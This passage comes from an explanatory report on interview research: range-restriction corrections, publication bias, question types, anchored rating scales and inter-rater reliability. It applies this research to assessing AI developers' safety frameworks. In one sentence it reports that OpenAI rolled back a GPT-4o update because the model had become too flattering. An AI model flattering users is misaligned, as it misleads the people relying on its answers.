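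The same steps raise the figure for structured interviews from 0.266 to 0.473. Almost half of each final figure therefore comes from two assumed averages, one for the criterion's reliability and one for the narrowing. Both types of interview get the same corrections, so these can't change which type has the higher figure.

### How the advantage can disappear

Oh and colleagues argue that this formula suits only direct range restriction, where an employer ranks applicants by interview rating alone and hires from the top. In practice, employers also consider test scores, references and work history, and some of the best applicants take jobs elsewhere. Selection then restricts the range of interview ratings indirectly.

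The distinction matters because every rating depends partly on luck. The interviewer may be tired, or the applicant may have a bad morning. Psychologists call the part of a rating that doesn't depend on luck the true score. An employer who hires on interview ratings alone selects people partly for good luck on the day. If the employer hires on other grounds, luck varies as much among the people hired as among the applicants, so if the ratings of those hired vary less, it must be because their true scores vary less.

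If the variance (the squared standard deviation) of all applicants' ratings is 1, then with a ratio of 0.68 the variance among those hired is 0.68², or 0.46. According to estimates by Oh and colleagues, luck accounts for 0.29 of the applicants' variance in unstructured interviews and 0.16 in structured ones.

For unstructured interviews, subtracting 0.29 from 0.46 leaves a true-score variance of 0.17 among those hired, compared with 0.71 among applicants. The standard deviation has therefore shrunk to 0.49 of its value among applicants. For structured interviews, the variance falls from 0.84 to 0.30, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.60 of its value among applicants. On these assumptions, hiring hides more of what an unstructured interview can predict, so the formula makes a larger correction for unstructured interviews.

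The correction first removes the effect of errors in both the interview ratings and the supervisors' ratings, which raises the observed 0.187 to about 0.40. Undoing the narrowing, with a ratio of 0.49, raises it to 0.66. Employers have to make decisions with imperfect interviews, so the last step puts the interview's own errors back, which lowers the figure to 0.56. Structured interviews also end up at 0.56.

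This tie depends on using the same ratio of 0.68 for both types. If hiring had narrowed the true scores equally, to 0.60, the same formulas would give 0.46 for unstructured interviews and 0.56 for structured ones. Luck makes up more of an unstructured rating, so equal narrowing of the true scores would narrow unstructured ratings less than structured ones. Researchers would need separate ratios for the two types to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

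Correcting for indirect range restriction doesn't always produce a tie between structured and unstructured interviews. In *Moving Forward Indirectly*, Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2014) applied the correction to a different data set of 92 correlations covering 7,389 people. For four levels of structure, from least to most, they got validities of 0.20, 0.46, 0.71 and 0.70. They also found several studies with both direct and indirect restriction, so they doubt that researchers should treat all restriction as indirect.

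Oh and colleagues also doubted the advantage because of possible publication bias. This bias occurs when the studies that researchers can find differ systematically from those that were carried out, typically because disappointing results go unpublished. Researchers can look for it by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so if the low side is sparse, some low results may be missing. A method called trim and fill estimates how many are missing, adds invented results that mirror those on the high side, and recalculates the average.

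For structured interviews and job performance, the method added 19 results to the existing 106. This lowered the observed correlation from 0.266 to 0.202, and the validity corrected for indirect range restriction from 0.56 to 0.45. The method added no results for unstructured interviews, so their corrected validity stayed at 0.56, higher than that of structured interviews. For training, the adjusted figures were 0.39 for structured interviews and 0.53 for unstructured ones.

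Small studies can report high validities for reasons other than publication bias. Someone studying 40 applicants may design the interview and train the interviewers more carefully than someone studying 2,000. Under trim and fill, the pattern would still count as a sign of missing studies. Oh and colleagues accept that nobody can test whether researchers suppressed low results, and they call the adjusted figures a sensitivity test. An older test for publication bias found none in the same data. Still, publication bias may be the more serious challenge to structured interviews. If the adjustment is right, the observed correlations are 0.202 for structured interviews and 0.187 for unstructured ones, so most of the advantage disappears before any correction for range restriction.

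Oh and colleagues suggest that unstructured interviews might do so well because they capture more of an applicant's general mental ability. In an earlier meta-analysis, interview ratings correlated with mental ability at 0.52 for interviews with little structure and 0.35 for highly structured ones. Oh and colleagues regarded mental ability as the best single predictor of job performance, but newer estimates of its validity are much lower, which weakens this explanation.

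### The case for smaller corrections

Those newer estimates come from a team led by Paul Sackett of the University of Minnesota, which believes that the field has been overcorrecting for decades. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains and updates figures that the team first published in 2022. It puts the validity of structured interviews at 0.42 and of unstructured interviews at 0.19, compared with 0.51 and 0.38 in a standard summary from 1998.

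Structured interviews now rank first among the selection methods compared. Job knowledge tests follow at 0.40, and scored questionnaires about a person's background at 0.38. The estimate for mental ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and to 0.23 in studies from this century.

The argument begins with how researchers collect their data. In a predictive study, they interview applicants and measure performance later. In a concurrent study, they interview current employees and compare the ratings with their current performance. About 80% of the studies in this field are concurrent.

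The reported ratios come from predictive studies, because normally only those have ratings for both applicants and the people hired. The narrowing in these studies can be large. In a concurrent study, the company hired its staff earlier and on other grounds, so their ratings on the new interview will be unusually close together only if it measures much the same thing as the original hiring method. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the narrowing becomes large only when the two correlate above 0.70 and the company had hired no more than one applicant in ten, and they think few studies meet both conditions. Applying a ratio from predictive studies to all the others therefore inflates the result. Where researchers have no sound estimate of the narrowing, Sackett and colleagues advise them not to correct for it.

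Oh and colleagues had noticed the same feature of the 1994 data. On average, 73% of the correlations they analysed came from concurrent studies or from interviews where test scores were available. They concluded that range restriction must be indirect and used the more powerful formula. Sackett and colleagues also conclude that restriction is indirect, but they therefore expect very little of it. The two groups disagree mainly about the size of the ratio. Sackett and colleagues' simulations of indirect restriction tended to give ratios of 0.90 or higher, according to *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a 2023 commentary critical of their advice.

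The formulas for indirect restriction no longer produce a tie when 0.90 replaces 0.68, with the same reliabilities among people already hired. The table shows the results for the 1994 job performance data under each set of assumptions.

| Correction | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Unreliable criterion only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Criterion and direct restriction, ratio 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
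| Criterion and indirect restriction, ratio 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Criterion and indirect restriction, ratio 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Criterion and indirect restriction, ratio 0.68, with publication bias adjustment | 0.45 | 0.56 |

No row in the table comes close to the 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones that Sackett and colleagues report. Their gap is about twice as wide as the one in the 1994 analysis, and better statistics can't fully explain the difference, so the underlying studies must differ too. An argument that relies on the size of their gap, and not just its direction, therefore depends on which studies they included.

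### Replies and counter-replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, object to the advice against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction, and describe conditions in which the restriction would be substantial. Sackett and colleagues accept in their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, that such conditions can occur, but consider them uncommon. They add that published studies often don't report how the employees were hired, so researchers lack the information needed to make a correction. If the restriction is small, leaving it uncorrected lowers the validity estimate only modestly.

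Other critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, questioned the premise that concurrent studies suffer less from range restriction. They argued that mental ability tests show similar observed correlations in concurrent and predictive studies, which suggests similar restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues dispute this inference in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, though they admit contributing to some loose terminology. Settling the matter for interviews would require knowing how widely the original applicants' ratings would have varied. The lack of this information is a good reason not to trust the ratio of 0.68, but it doesn't show that the true ratio is close to 1.

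In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) criticise the ranking of selection methods for comparing validities corrected for range restriction with uncorrected ones, and for comparing methods of measurement, such as interviews, with psychological qualities, such as mental ability. An interviewer can ask about technical knowledge, honesty or getting along with colleagues, so the validity of interviews partly depends on what the interviewers chose to ask about. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) answer both points and add that most of the criticisms are unrelated to their principle of leaving out poorly supported corrections.

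Bobko and colleagues have a good case against reading much into structured interviews ranking first. Structured interviews lead job knowledge tests by only 0.02, and a small correction to one figure but not the other could reverse the order. Their objections matter less for the choice between structured and unstructured interviews, since both are methods, though they may still measure different qualities.

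In *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (2025), Wingate, Bourdage and Steel examine what interviews measure through a meta-analysis of ratings of separate qualities instead of one overall rating. It covers both task performance, meaning the core duties of a job, and contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), a trade article about their findings, reports that the sample included more than 30,000 people, that interviews explained about 9% of the variation in job performance, and that both structured and unstructured interviews had low accuracy.

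That percentage is the square of the correlation, so 9% corresponds to a validity of 0.30. Structured interviews, which ranked first with a validity of 0.42, explain about 18%, and unstructured interviews, at 0.19, explain about 4%. The trade article's figure lies between the two averages that Sackett and colleagues published, although the article makes interviews sound like a failure.

### The spread around the average

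Two employers who both use structured interviews can get very different results. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from about −0.01 to 0.39 for unstructured ones. A good unstructured interview can therefore predict better than a poor structured one.

Assuming validities follow a bell curve within each type, a randomly chosen structured interview would predict better than a randomly chosen unstructured one about 82% of the time, based on Sackett and colleagues' averages and spreads. With the 1994 figures, it would do so about 65% of the time.

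The two analyses also differ on the worst cases. In the 1994 data, 90% of structured interviews had a validity above 0.09, while 90% of unstructured interviews had a validity above 0.17. An employer who mainly wanted to avoid an interview that predicts very poorly would therefore have chosen an unstructured one. The newer figures reverse that choice, with corresponding values of 0.18 for structured interviews and −0.01 for unstructured ones.

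Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, note that structured interviews vary more than the other top-ranked methods, and want researchers to study this variation instead of refining the average. One likely cause is that the label covers many different procedures. Designers can choose from as many as 18 ways of adding structure and use about six on average, so two structured interviews may have little in common. Some also demand a lot of applicants' memory, because they have to quickly recall a suitable past experience in detail and turn it into a clear answer.

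Speaking ability can also distort the results. Huffcutt and Murphy describe an excellent tax accountant who seems distant in the interview and loses the job to a livelier but less capable candidate. Fluency is relevant when hiring a salesperson, but for most accountants it introduces error that careful rating scales don't fully remove.

Some of the variation probably comes from how job performance was measured rather than from the interviews. Sackett and colleagues note that researchers often don't report what "overall performance" included. One supervisor may have rated only how well people did their main tasks, while another also considered whether they helped colleagues.

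### What survives every method of correction

Both types of interview predict job performance to some degree, since every pooled average is above zero whichever correction researchers apply. Structured interviews have no demonstrated advantage in predicting success in training, and under Oh and colleagues' corrections they predict it clearly less well than unstructured interviews do.

Structured interviews have a higher observed correlation with job performance than unstructured ones, and they stay ahead under any correction that treats the two types alike. The lead disappears only under methods that assume either that measuring performance only among people who were hired lowered the correlation more for unstructured interviews, or that many studies with weak results for structured interviews are missing. Both assumptions are possible, but researchers have not confirmed either.

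An employer who wants to predict job performance therefore has reason to prefer a structured interview, but not to expect a large improvement from structure alone. All these studies also compare interviews that differ in several ways at once. Structured interviews in the 1994 data usually combined fixed questions, model answers and a rating procedure, so the averages don't show how much each contributed.

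## Standard questions and anchored rating scales

An assessor with little time to prepare needs to know which parts of a structured interview are worth the effort. Researchers have studied the separate parts much less than whole interviews, but questions and scales each seem to help. In 2004, Kutcher and Bragger tested whether structure reduces bias against overweight applicants. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) reports that standardizing only the questions reduced the bias, while standardizing the method of evaluation as well eliminated it.

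### The elements of a structured interview

In 1997, Campion, Palmer and Campion listed 15 things an employer can do to structure an interview. Seven concern its content and eight how interviewers evaluate it. Levashina and colleagues counted how often each appeared in 104 interviews that researchers described between 1997 and 2010.

| Group | Element | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Use better types of questions | 78% |
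| Content | Ask every applicant the same questions | 74% |
| Content | Base the questions on a job analysis | 71% |
| Content | Limit prompting and follow-up questions | 27% |
| Content | Hold longer interviews or ask more questions | 19% |
| Content | Control what else interviewers know about the applicant | 17% |
| Content | Take no questions from the applicant until afterwards | 6% |
| Evaluation | Rate each answer, or use several scales | 71% |
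| Evaluation | Use anchored rating scales | 66% |
| Evaluation | Train the interviewers | 52% |
| Evaluation | Use more than one interviewer | 45% |
| Evaluation | Take detailed notes | 19% |
| Evaluation | Use the same interviewers for all applicants | 13% |
| Evaluation | Combine the ratings by formula | 11% |
| Evaluation | Don't discuss applicants between interviews | 4% |

The true shares are probably higher, since papers often leave out details of how the interviews were run. But most of these interviews had prepared questions and a rating for each answer, while few had rules for how interviewers should behave between one applicant and the next. The research therefore offers much more evidence about how to design a good interview form than about how interviewers should behave on the day.

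A job analysis is a study of what people in a job have to do. The equivalent in assessing an AI developer is to work out what good risk management requires before deciding what to ask.

In 2005, Chapman and Zweig looked at what interviewers actually did and identified four dimensions: asking consistent questions, asking sophisticated ones, standardising the evaluation and building rapport. Rapport, the small talk that puts an applicant at ease, is not among the 15 elements in the 1997 list of what employers could do. Interviewers who build it feel better about the interview, but Barrick and colleagues found that first impressions from this stage were related to interviewers' later ratings and to real job offers. Small talk might reveal something useful about a salesperson, but Levashina and colleagues advise employers to drop, shorten or script it.

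An assessor who has lunch with a developer's safety team faces the same problem. She could avoid it by writing down her ratings before lunch.

### Past-behaviour and situational questions

The "better types of questions" in the table are mostly of two kinds. A past-behaviour question asks what someone did in a real situation, on the theory that people tend to behave as they have before. A situational question asks what they would do in an imagined one, on the theory that intentions predict behaviour. The psychologists who introduced situational questions built a dilemma into each, because otherwise the right answer would be too obvious. For instance, they asked sawmill workers to choose between going to work and caring for a sick relative.

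Past-behaviour questions predict job performance slightly better than situational questions. Two meta-analyses found an average validity, without corrections, of 0.31 for past-behaviour questions and 0.25 or 0.26 for situational ones. A third, which covered only situational questions, found 0.35. Interviewers agree with each other about equally well on answers to both types.

The gap between past-behaviour and situational questions seems wider in complex jobs. In a 2004 meta-analysis, situational questions had a validity of 0.27 in simple jobs but 0.18 in complex ones, while past-behaviour questions stayed at about 0.30. A 2002 meta-analysis found that both types did worse in complex jobs, but past-behaviour questions still had the higher validity, at 0.31 compared with 0.23. Individual studies disagree. One found that only past-behaviour questions predicted performance in a complex job,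 and another found that situational questions predicted teamwork at least as well as past-behaviour questions did.

All these averages may somewhat overstate how well the questions predict performance. In the 2004 meta-analysis, both types of question had validities about 0.10 lower when researchers interviewed real applicants instead of current employees. Employees may have drawn on experience from the same job in which researchers measured their performance, or applicants may have distorted their answers.

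Levashina and colleagues recommend using both types, since situational questions mainly measure what people know and past-behaviour questions mainly measure experience. Using both would suit a safety assessment for the same reason. An assessor can learn whether staff know their own framework by asking what would happen if a model crossed a danger threshold, and whether they follow it by asking what happened the last time a test result worried someone. Some of the most important events have never occurred at a given developer, so the assessor can only ask about those with situational questions.

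### Follow-up questions

In Blackman's 2002 mock interviews, interviewers asked an average of 4.2 follow-up questions in unstructured interviews and 0.6 in structured ones. Each follow-up can lead one applicant to a topic that the others are not asked about. In a 1969 experiment by Schwab and Heneman, interviewers agreed more closely when they could not ask follow-up questions.

Consulting firms and many practitioners still want follow-up questions, because first answers are often incomplete. A shy applicant may describe excellent work in only a few words. Anthropic's apparent misreading of the British government's request in 2023 is a similar case.

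There is very little evidence on whether it is better to ban follow-up questions or limit them. Of the 17 sets of interview conditions that Levashina and colleagues could classify, eight banned follow-ups, eight limited them or planned them in advance, and one allowed them freely. They expect planned follow-ups to give higher validity than either extreme, but researchers have yet to test this. In the meantime, they suggest writing neutral follow-ups beforehand, making them available for every applicant, and using them only when an answer is clearly inadequate. Neutral wording matters because a follow-up can reveal what the interviewer wants to hear.

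### An experiment with random answers

*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) gives a reason to distrust the feeling, which an experienced assessor may have, that she learns more from an open conversation than from prepared questions, which are a nuisance.

In their main experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, subject and courses. Before predicting, they also saw the student's earlier average grade and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most made a second prediction about a student they had not met, using only that student's file.

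Of the 76 interviewers, 25 could ask whatever they liked, and 51 could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For 26 of those 51, the interviewee secretly began answering at random after a break halfway through. The interviewee took the first letters of the last two words in each question and answered yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. So "Do you study every day?" would get a yes and "Do you study every night?" a no, whatever the truth.

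| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Earlier average grade alone | 0.65 |
| Students' predictions from the file, without an interview | 0.61 |
| Students' predictions after any interview | 0.31 |
| – after a free conversation | 0.29 |
| – after truthful answers to two-option questions | 0.20 |
| – after partly random answers to two-option questions | 0.42 |

The interviews made predictions worse. The differences in accuracy between the three kinds of interview were small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the students who heard random answers were better judges. Those students were no less likely to think the interview had given them valuable information. They rated their agreement that it had at 3.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.0 and 3.1 in the other groups.

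Dana and colleagues describe two effects. The first is dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good information they already have. The second is sensemaking, the habit of fitting almost any answer into a coherent story. A woman one of them knew arrived at a job interview thinking she was five minutes early, but the panel had expected her 25 minutes earlier. She got the job, and one interviewer admired how calm she was about being so late, though the panel asked no questions that tested this impression.

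In a second experiment, which gave weaker results, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26). Earlier grades were also a poorer guide for this group of interviewees, at 0.37. The students still made sense of random answers, however. When the researchers revealed that half the recordings contained random answers, 19 of the 32 students who had watched such a recording still thought it was genuine. In a third study, 96 of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none when predicting grades.

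The main experiment covered only seven semesters' grades from five interviewees, so the exact size of the drop from 0.61 to 0.31 is unreliable. It also compared having an interview with having none, and did not test a prepared list of questions. An assessor of AI developers has no single fact as informative as a student's earlier grades, so a conversation has less good evidence to dilute. The finding about confidence transfers more easily. An assessor who leaves a meeting feeling that she understands the company might have felt the same after a meaningless one. An easy safeguard is to rate the documents before she meets anyone and write down a reason for every rating she changes afterwards.

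### From a vague question to a request for records

"Do you take evaluations seriously?" is a useless question because every developer will say yes. Real surveys contain milder versions of it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) "controllable, safe and beneficial". Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and OpenAI replied that they had an internal plan, and xAI replied that it was working on one, which gives a reviewer little to assess.

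The same survey also included questions whose answers a reviewer could check. One was whether the company could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had successfully tested this in the past year. Zhipu AI and xAI ticked the box. OpenAI instead described rolling back an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become too flattering. This is a better answer than a tick because outsiders can look up what happened and when.

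Even a question about past behaviour can be too loose. The survey asked whether the company's latest flagship model was the same version that had gone through the final safety evaluations. All three companies answered yes. OpenAI added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. This is reasonable, but it isn't quite what "the same version" suggests. A company that answered yes and said nothing more would have received the same credit.

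A better version of the opening question would be:

> For the last model you released, which tests for dangerous capabilities did your framework require, when did each one finish, and who approved the release after seeing the results? Please send the test reports and the record of the approval.

Asking about the last model stops the company from choosing its best example. The dates show whether testing came before the decision, and the records let the assessor check the company's answers. As prepared follow-ups, she could ask every developer which version of the model each test used and whether anyone changed the release plan because of a result. If a developer has not yet released a model under its framework, she could instead ask a situational question that poses a dilemma, such as what would happen, and who would decide, if a test for biological risk needed four more days and the launch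 was tomorrow.

One release may be unrepresentative, so asking about the last three is better if time allows. Assessors should also decide beforehand how to treat a refusal to send records. A company that won't share its test reports may still have them, and if assessors treat such refusals differently, scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the company.

### How to build an anchored scale

In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a way to write rating-scale anchors that different raters would understand in the same way. They had developed it for rating nurses, and called it retranslation because it resembles checking a translation by having a second person translate it back.

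Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994), in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*, used a version of the method for the US Army and recorded the numbers at each step:

1. **Collect incidents.** In seven workshops, 93 supervisors wrote 841 short accounts of effective or ineffective supervision. They described the background, what the supervisor did and what followed.
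2. **Sort them.** Three psychologists independently grouped the incidents into categories, compared their results and tried again on a new batch. They ended up with 12 categories, such as resolving conflicts between employees.
3. **Have a second group re-sort them.** The researchers gave 600 usable incidents to 66 other supervisors, with at least 16 judging each incident. For 421 of the 600, at least half of the judges chose the same category.
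4. **Scale them.** The same judges rated how effective the behaviour in each incident was, from 1 to 9.
5. **Keep those with agreement.** The researchers dropped any incident whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.333, which left 325.

It is unclear what an incident illustrates if it fails at the third step, and how good it is if it fails at the fifth. People who knew the job wrote the 600 incidents, yet almost half failed one test or the other. An assessor who writes anchors alone in an afternoon should expect a similar share to be unclear.

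The method works badly for the middle of a scale. Of the 325 surviving incidents, 57% described high performance and about 40% low performance, while fewer than ten fell in between. People remember excellent and terrible supervisors more readily than average ones. Sadacca and colleagues therefore had to write most of the middle descriptions themselves, as compromises between the high and low ones. This would be awkward when rating AI developers, since many of them probably belong in the middle.

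It also takes a lot of work. In the Army project, 159 supervisors each spent about four hours in a workshop, which comes to more than 600 hours, not counting the researchers' time. A project on military officers collected over 3,000 incidents, according to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991). An easier method may exist for interviews. In *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) asked 68 people 12 questions about social skills online and found their answers good enough to build scales from.

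Critics also worry that incident collection can miss important behaviours that nobody happens to report. This worry is greater for AI safety because the most serious events an assessor considers have not happened, so no one can describe how a company handled them.

### What anchors improve

Evidence from interviews favours anchored scales. In 2002, Taylor and Small combined 19 studies of past-behaviour interviews and found an average validity of 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without. Inter-rater reliability was 0.77 with anchors and 0.73 without.

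Closer agreement can explain very little of that gain. Under the standard formula, validity rises with the square root of reliability, so raising reliability from 0.73 to 0.77 would increase a validity of 0.26 only to about 0.27. Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors also direct interviewers' attention to behaviour that matters for the job. Employers who write anchors may also write better questions. Taylor and Small compared different studies, not the same interviews with and without anchors, so their figures can't show what caused the gain.

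Experiments with individual scales give more direct support. Maurer found in 2002 that behavioural anchors made ratings more accurate and brought raters closer together. Job experts who used the anchors did no better than raters who knew nothing about the job. This is encouraging for a board or an insurer without a specialist, although an expert still has to write the anchors. In 2006, Reilly and colleagues compared five-point scales that had five anchors, two anchors or none. Ratings were least open to bias against disabled applicants when every point had an anchor.

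Nobody has established whether anchors should quote a typical answer or describe it in general terms, or how long an anchor should be. A long anchor covers more cases, but interviewers may stop reading it.

Research on performance appraisals, in which supervisors rate employees' work over months or a year, is much less favourable. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) compared Smith and Kendall's anchored scales with unanchored scales for the same qualities, and with scales for qualities chosen in advance. In all three formats, raters gave scores that were too high (leniency) and failed to distinguish one person's separate qualities (halo).

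Anchors borrowed from another workplace can make ratings worse. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* reports an experiment in which supervisors used a scale of Smith and Kendall's type that people in another workplace had developed. They agreed slightly more and felt more confident than with a simple numerical scale, but they also rated more leniently and distinguished less well between employees, probably because some anchors didn't suit the new workplace and the raters had no part in writing them. An assessor runs the same risk when applying anchors written for a company with thousands of staff to one with 50.

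In 1980, these results led Landy and Farr to call for a moratorium on research into rating formats, which Landy lifted in 2009. In slides reviewing the dispute, Gorman (2021) notes that the case against formats rested almost entirely on "errors" such as leniency and halo, which are poor indicators of rating quality. For example, a supervisor who accurately rates a strong team will look lenient. The appraisal studies therefore show that anchors don't eliminate leniency or halo, but they leave open whether anchors make ratings more accurate.

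Memory is also a reason to expect anchors to work better in interviews than in appraisals. Supervisors tend to remember employees by broad traits, such as initiative or maturity, and the National Research Council points out that they may reconstruct specific behaviour from those traits when filling in a form. An interviewer can rate an answer she has just heard, and an assessor of a developer can keep the document open beside the scale. The assessor loses that advantage if she reads everything before filling in the form.

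Raters also need practice with the particular scale they will use. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* describes an experiment in which agreement was higher when the training matched the format. For a short assessment, all the assessors could practice for an hour by rating the same two or three sample answers and comparing their reasons.

### Testing the wording of two existing scales

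Neither of the two most detailed scales for safety frameworks attaches examples to its levels in the way Smith and Kendall proposed. Readers can still use their method to judge a scale's wording, by checking whether people who had no part in writing the scale would put the same passage at the same level.

SaferAI gives a framework 25% on a criterion it has "partially addressed", with few details, and 50% on one it has "moderately addressed", with important gaps. In everyday English, "partially" and "moderately" don't have a clear order, and the added phrases overlap, since a passage with few details usually has important gaps. Suppose a framework's only statement on halting a release is "The safety team may delay a launch if test results raise serious concerns." Two scorers could both apply the scale correctly and give different scores. One could give it 50% because it names a team and a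 trigger but leaves out who makes the final decision, while the other could give it 25% because one sentence is not much detail.

SaferAI's checklists for each criterion should reduce this problem, and some of its published scores could be turned into proper anchors. On the criterion about an executive risk officer, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 25% to G42, Cohere and Microsoft, which mentioned a related role without detail, and 75% to Anthropic, which documented a similar position in detail. A new scorer could apply that distinction to another framework without interpreting "partially".

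The quotations that SaferAI published with its 780 scores could be used for a full retranslation. Someone could remove the scores, give the quotations to outsiders and ask them to choose a criterion and a level for each. Passages that most of them put back under the same criterion and level would become the anchors. The Army researchers estimated 60 to 90 seconds per incident, so one person would need 13 to 20 hours for all 780, and a group could divide the work.

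The rubric by Alaga and colleagues is harder to test because its grade descriptions contain even less that distinguishes one grade from the next. Each description states how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort is in proportion to the stakes. From C down to F, the rubric describes the effort as "just short of commensurate with the stakes", not commensurate, clearly not commensurate and far from commensurate. These descriptions differ only in degree, so graders must rely on their own sense of how much effort the stakes warrant.

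The three statements can also point to different grades. A small company might put in the effort of a B but produce a framework with the major weaknesses of a D, and the rubric has no rule for that case. The general wording is practical because one set of six descriptions serves all seven criteria, whereas specific anchors would require 42 descriptions. General wording may be good enough for a panel of experts who discuss their reasons, but specific anchors would be more useful to two assessors working alone for two days.

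These are predictions from the wording. Only an actual re-sorting exercise could show how often scorers would confuse the levels.

### A sample scale for halting a release

SaferAI found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto over steps such as pausing development. The power to halt a release is therefore a good test case for an anchored scale. An assessor could ask, "Who can halt the release of a model, and when did that person last do so or rehearse it? Please send the written procedure and the record." The scale below is an illustration and has not been through the steps that Smith and Kendall recommend.

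| Score | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | No written procedure names anyone who can halt a release, and staff give different names or none. |
| 2 | Staff all name the same person, but no written procedure gives that person the power. |
| 3 | A written procedure gives a named person the power, but there is no record of that person using or rehearsing it in the past two years. |
| 4 | As for 3, except that a dated record shows the person halting or delaying a release, or rehearsing this, in the past two years. |
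| 5 | As for 4, and those responsible for the launch cannot overrule the person. Only the board can, and it must record its reasons. |

Every point on the scale has an anchor that describes something an assessor can find in a document or hear from staff. The anchors don't use words such as "adequate" or "robust". The developer in the earlier invented example gets a 3 because its head of safety had written authority to halt a release, but nobody remembered her using it. Rehearsals count towards a 4 because a company shouldn't lose points for never having had a reason to halt a release.

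Before using the scale, the assessor can run a small version of the retranslation test by writing a dozen short cases and asking six colleagues to score them separately. The Army's limit of 1.333 applied to a nine-point scale. A five-point scale spans four steps instead of eight, so the equivalent limit is about 0.67.

In one case, the head of safety has written authority to delay launches and used it in March, but the head of product can overrule her. Six colleagues score the case 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The standard deviation is 0.63, which is low enough for the case to serve as an example of a 4.

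In another case, the chief executive of a small company stopped a launch last year, and everyone there knows he can do so again, but nothing is in writing. The scores are 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1.21. Some colleagues based their scores on the missing procedure and others on the halted launch. The scale's author has to decide which matters more. If she wants the written procedure to be essential, she can add "even if that person has halted a release before" to level 2. If she thinks a real halt is better evidence than a document, she needs to rewrite levels 3 and 4.

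## How far assessors agree and how many are needed

Two interviewers who separately meet the same applicant often give different ratings. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) pooled 111 inter-rater reliability coefficients from job interviews to measure how closely interviewers agree. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000), in *The Employment Interview*, report that the average coefficient for one-to-one interviews in that study was 0.59 when the interviews were highly structured and 0.37 when they were unstructured. Judge and colleagues expect the ordinary interview to be close to the lower figure because most employers hold unstructured interviews.

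Low reliability limits validity, because the part of a rating that is due to luck can't predict anything. A rating's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so the ceiling is 0.77 for a reliability of 0.59 and 0.61 for one of 0.37. Conway and colleagues estimated lower ceilings, of 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. These correspond to reliabilities of about 0.45 and 0.12, so they must have used lower reliabilities than the two averages or allowed for other errors as well. The exact ceilings are uncertain, but both calculations give a lower one for unstructured interviews.

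Reliability varied with the interviewers' training and with whether the employer had fixed the questions, the scoring of answers and the method of combining ratings. Fixed questions made more difference when interviewers met the applicant separately than when they sat on a panel. This makes sense because panel members all hear the same questions.

More structure may not always produce more agreement. Oh and colleagues took the fourth of Conway and colleagues' five levels of structure as typical of structured interviews, because they consider the fifth unrealistically strict. The reliability they used for the fourth level works out at about 0.65 among people already hired, higher than the 0.59 for highly structured interviews.

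Assessors also agree more when the group they rate is more varied. Among all applicants, rather than only those hired, Oh and colleagues' figures rise to 0.71 for unstructured interviews and 0.84 for structured ones. Assessors of AI developers would likewise agree more about a ranking from Anthropic to Mistral than about the order of the top three.

### Panels and separate interviews

Huffcutt and colleagues made the largest recent estimate in *Employment Interview Reliability* (2013), combining 125 reliability coefficients covering 32,428 people. The average reliability was 0.74 when a panel watched one interview and 0.44 when interviewers met the applicant separately. They found lower reliability than they expected in highly structured interviews that different interviewers held separately, and suggest that researchers look into why.

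The gap between 0.74 and 0.44 reflects three kinds of error. An applicant may forget her best example when asked for it, which psychologists call random response error. She may have slept badly and do worse all morning, which is transient error. Two interviewers may score the same answer differently, which is conspect error.

Only conspect error can make panel members disagree. If the applicant forgets her best example, they all miss it, and they may agree perfectly on a rating that is too low. Interviewers who see her separately on different days get different answers and may ask different questions, so all three kinds of error lower their agreement. The figure of 0.44 is therefore the better estimate of how closely ratings would agree if someone repeated the whole assessment.

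The two averages come from different sets of studies. If both applied to the same interviews, 44% of the variation in ratings would come from lasting differences between applicants, 30% from what applicants happened to say that day, and 26% from differences in scoring. Better rating scales could then remove at most the 26% that comes from scoring.

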